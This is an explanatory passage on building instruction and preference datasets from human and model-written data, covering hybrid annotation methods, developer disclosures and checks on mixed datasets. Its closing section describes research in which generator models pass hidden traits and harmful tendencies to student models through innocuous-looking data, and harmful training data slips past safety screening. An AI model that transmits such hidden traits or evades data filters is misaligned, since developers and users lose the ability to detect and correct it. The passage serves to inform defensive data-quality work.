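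A student trained directly on the 29,000 real seeds scored 16.77% on AlpacaEval 2, slightly above the 15.63% for a student trained on 100,000 synthetic instructions. The gap is about the size of the benchmark's margin of error, and the comparison is fair only if the same model answered both sets. Still, it suggests that a good real request was as useful for training as several synthetic ones, and that the synthetic method scored higher overall because it produced a million of them.

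The selection criteria can also remove the short, incomplete requests that distinguish human instructions from a model's, even when a pipeline starts from nearly two million real conversations. Only about 4% of the human instructions met all seven criteria, compared with 45% of the generated ones before filtering. The researchers also discarded generated instructions that scored below 3, partly because these tend to be unclear or ambiguous. Fewer than 1% scored that low, so the generator rarely produced vague requests.

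### Model drafts with human corrections

People can also review examples after a model writes them, as in a 2022 method from Liu and colleagues. They trained a classifier on MultiNLI and looked for examples where its confidence in the right answer kept changing during training, since these tend to be instructive. They then gave GPT-3 groups of five examples with similar reasoning and had it write more. One group relied on 5% and 95% being complements, and GPT-3 wrote a pair about 1% of seats being vacant and 99% being occupied.

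To build the WANLI dataset, two crowd workers reviewed each of the 118,724 drafts that remained after automatic filtering. They chose the label and could edit the text or reject it. The final dataset has 107,885 examples, and the workers had revised only 3.54% of them.

The labels were probably the more important contribution. The filter kept drafts meant as implications, contradictions and neither in equal thirds, but only 15% of the finished training set was labeled as contradictions. GPT-3 could imitate the pattern of an example, but the intended label was often wrong, and people corrected it.

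A classifier trained on WANLI did better than one trained on MultiNLI on all eight out-of-domain tests, using about a quarter as much training data. On HANS, which tests whether models rely on word overlap, accuracy rose from 78.1% to 89.3%. More human-written data doesn't help if it teaches the shortcuts that a hybrid dataset was meant to avoid. Adding the human-written MultiNLI examples to WANLI lowered scores on seven of the eight tests and cut HANS accuracy to 82.0%.

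The researchers couldn't afford to vary the steps, so they don't know how much of the gain came from the people, from GPT-3 or from the choice of examples. In early trials, reviewers who edited freely brought back the old clues, so the researchers asked for minimal changes in the final guidelines. Many of the edits also cleared up ambiguous references, which makes sense for a task with one correct label. But the same kind of edit would remove useful ambiguity from requests meant to teach an assistant to ask questions.

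### Sending the hard comparisons to people

Human effort achieves more if people see only the cases that models get wrong. HyPER, a method by Miranda and colleagues (2025), applies this idea to preference data. People judge selected pairs of responses, a model judges the rest, and both sets of labels go into training. The method does not address who should write the requests.

RLTHF, which Xu and colleagues developed mainly at Microsoft, shows how the selection can work. A general-purpose model first labels every pair, and the researchers train a reward model on those labels. The reward model gives each response a score $r$, and the probability it assigns to response A being better than response B is

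$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Suppose the general-purpose model preferred A in three pairs, and the differences in score are 3, −0.3 and −3. The probabilities are about 0.95, 0.43 and 0.05. The first label agrees with the overall pattern of the data, so the method keeps it. The second is doubtful and goes to a person. The third conflicts so strongly with the pattern that the method simply reverses it. The researchers then retrain the reward model on the confident and corrected labels, and repeat the process.

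On two datasets, one of assistant conversations and one of summaries, the resulting labels were about as accurate as full human annotation with 6% to 7% of the human work. Models trained on them outperformed models trained on the full set of human labels. This comparison measures how much human effort the method saves, but it doesn't measure what people know that models don't.

The automatic reversals could introduce errors in unusual cases, because a label that conflicts with the overall pattern may be either a mistake or a correct label for an exceptional request. For example, if long, detailed answers are normally better but one user urgently needs a single phone number, reversing the label that favors the short answer would create an error that nobody checks.

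A related danger is that a model may predict some people's preferences much worse than others'. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, therefore choose whose judgements to collect as well as which ones. The approximate value of asking person $i$ about comparison $j$ is

$$\Delta_{ij} \approx \frac{s_{ij}}{M}\, w_i\, (U_i + \varepsilon)^{\rho-1}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the model's expected error on that comparison, $M$ the number of comparisons per person, $w_i$ a weight for groups the developer wants to favour, and $U_i$ a measure from 0 to 1 of how accurately the current labels reflect that person. The researchers set $\varepsilon$ to 0.5 and, in their fairness-minded version, $\rho$ to −5. With those values, and everything else equal, a question to someone with a $U_i$ of 0.6 is worth about four times as much as a question to someone with a $U_i$ of 0.9.

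The researchers collected true labels for 20% of comparisons and recovered 75% to 86% of the difference between training on model-predicted labels and training on true ones. But the "true" labels were synthetic preferences belonging to invented people. The researchers also used real survey answers from four regions, but only to test the choice of questions, and they didn't train a model on the result. The method may well work with real people, but this experiment doesn't establish that.

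*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes another way to divide the labelling between people and models. For each new pair, the procedure finds similar pairs that people have already labelled and puts them in the prompt as examples. Several models then vote on the new pair. Each human judgement, right or wrong, can thus influence many model judgements.

### What developers disclose

Almost all exact figures for the proportions of human and model-written data come from open projects. Anyone can count the examples in RE-WILD or see which sources supplied the templates in FineInstructions. The Allen Institute for AI has released its Tülu 3 mixture and the training data for its OLMo 2 models.

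The best sources on commercial models are now the summaries of training content that the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish since August 2025. Developers were slow to comply, and that December Open Future complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) that OpenAI and Google had released new models with only very brief descriptions of the data. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, is dated July 2026, about eight months after Gemini 3 came out.

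OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) confirms that the company combines data from users, models and professionals. OpenAI uses people's interactions with products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to their privacy settings and opt-outs. It generates synthetic data with earlier models, including GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and with specialised models, both its own and other companies'. It says the specialised models may write examples for areas such as instruction following, reasoning, coding and safety. It also worked with experienced professionals to create data about real office work.

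OpenAI says it uses specialised models particularly for subjects, languages and formats where specialised data is scarce. Critics expect generators to do worst in these areas. Putri and colleagues' Sundanese questions show the risk, though the generator in that study was much older. Developers working in these areas have little human data for training or for checking the synthetic examples.

Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is less specific. It lists public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. It is unclear from this wording whether the private datasets include users' chats. Anthropic also hires crowd workers through other companies to choose between responses, evaluate safety and attack the models in tests. None of these jobs involves writing example answers.

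Google says it trains its open-weight model Gemma 4 on data from users of its products, such as chats with Gemini Apps, with consent where the law requires it. Outsiders can run the model but can't inspect those chats.

These statements are all general. Neither OpenAI's summary nor the training-data section of Anthropic's card gives the share of instructions or responses that people wrote, and the official template doesn't require it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers report the size of their data only within broad ranges, and the level of detail is a compromise with trade secrecy. OpenAI ticked the top range for text, which is more than 10 trillion tokens. A million instruction examples of 500 tokens each would make up at most 0.005% of that, so the reported range would stay the same even if the source of every example changed from people to models or the reverse.

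The template also lists user data, web data and synthetic data as separate sources. A FineInstructions pair would belong to all three, since a model joins a user's phrasing to a passage from a website. As more data is made this way, a single figure for the "human share" will be less informative, even if developers publish one.

### Checking a mixed dataset

Near-duplicates are the easiest fault to find. Zhu, Xu and colleagues grouped instructions whose embeddings had a similarity above 0.85, then kept one from each group along with every ungrouped instruction. This protects rare requests but discards information about how common each request is. If 5,000 people ask for help with a cover letter and one asks for help with a eulogy, each request may end up in the training set once. A developer who wants the assistant to be best at common tasks needs to record the original counts.

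Real users and generator models can both reproduce benchmark questions, so the data needs a separate check for overlap with test questions. Patel and colleagues removed matching word sequences from their source queries and again from the generated pairs. Barbero and colleagues' work on OLMo 2 showed that reworded copies can escape such a search, so a search by meaning is worth adding.

Records of where data came from are often wrong or too coarse. Zhu and colleagues listed UltraChat among the human-labelled datasets behind their seeds, but classed it as synthetic in a later comparison, so some of their "real" questions may have come from a model. Developers can fix this by recording the author of the instruction and the author of the response separately for every pair, along with the name of any model involved. *Skywork-Reward-V2* uses a simple version of this for preference labels, with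 human judgements in a "gold" set and model judgements in a "silver" one. After every round, the developers check the results against another set of human labels. Without such records, a developer can't run the source-by-source tests that Clarke and colleagues' work calls for.

Records of origin also matter when developers test the student on real requests, because a conversation that has served as a seed or template is no longer a fair test. Developers should set some conversations aside before generation begins, preferably from users who appear nowhere else in the data. Even then, a good score from a model judge isn't enough, because people may not share the judge's preferences, as the Berkeley study found. The published tests of RE-WILD, FineInstructions and SynthQuestions all relied on benchmarks, so it is still unclear whether ordinary users would notice the improvements.

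Some faults in model-written data can't be seen in the data itself. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a generator model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write lists of numbers. A student model trained on those lists also showed a stronger preference for owls, although the lists never mentioned them. Harmful tendencies could pass to a student in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations. The effect mostly appeared when the generator and the student came from the same base model.

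Anyone who replaces human responses with a model's therefore faces a tradeoff. A model closely related to the student is a natural source of the familiar responses that Ren and colleagues found useful, but it is also the kind of generator most likely to pass on hidden traits. A generator from another model family should reduce this risk, though the student may learn less well from it. Using real users' instructions doesn't remove the risk, because the student learns to imitate the responses.

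Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that harmful training data can pass safety screening, so filtering alone is not enough. Developers also have to test the generator for unwanted traits before it writes any data, and test the trained student for the same traits on tasks unrelated to that data.
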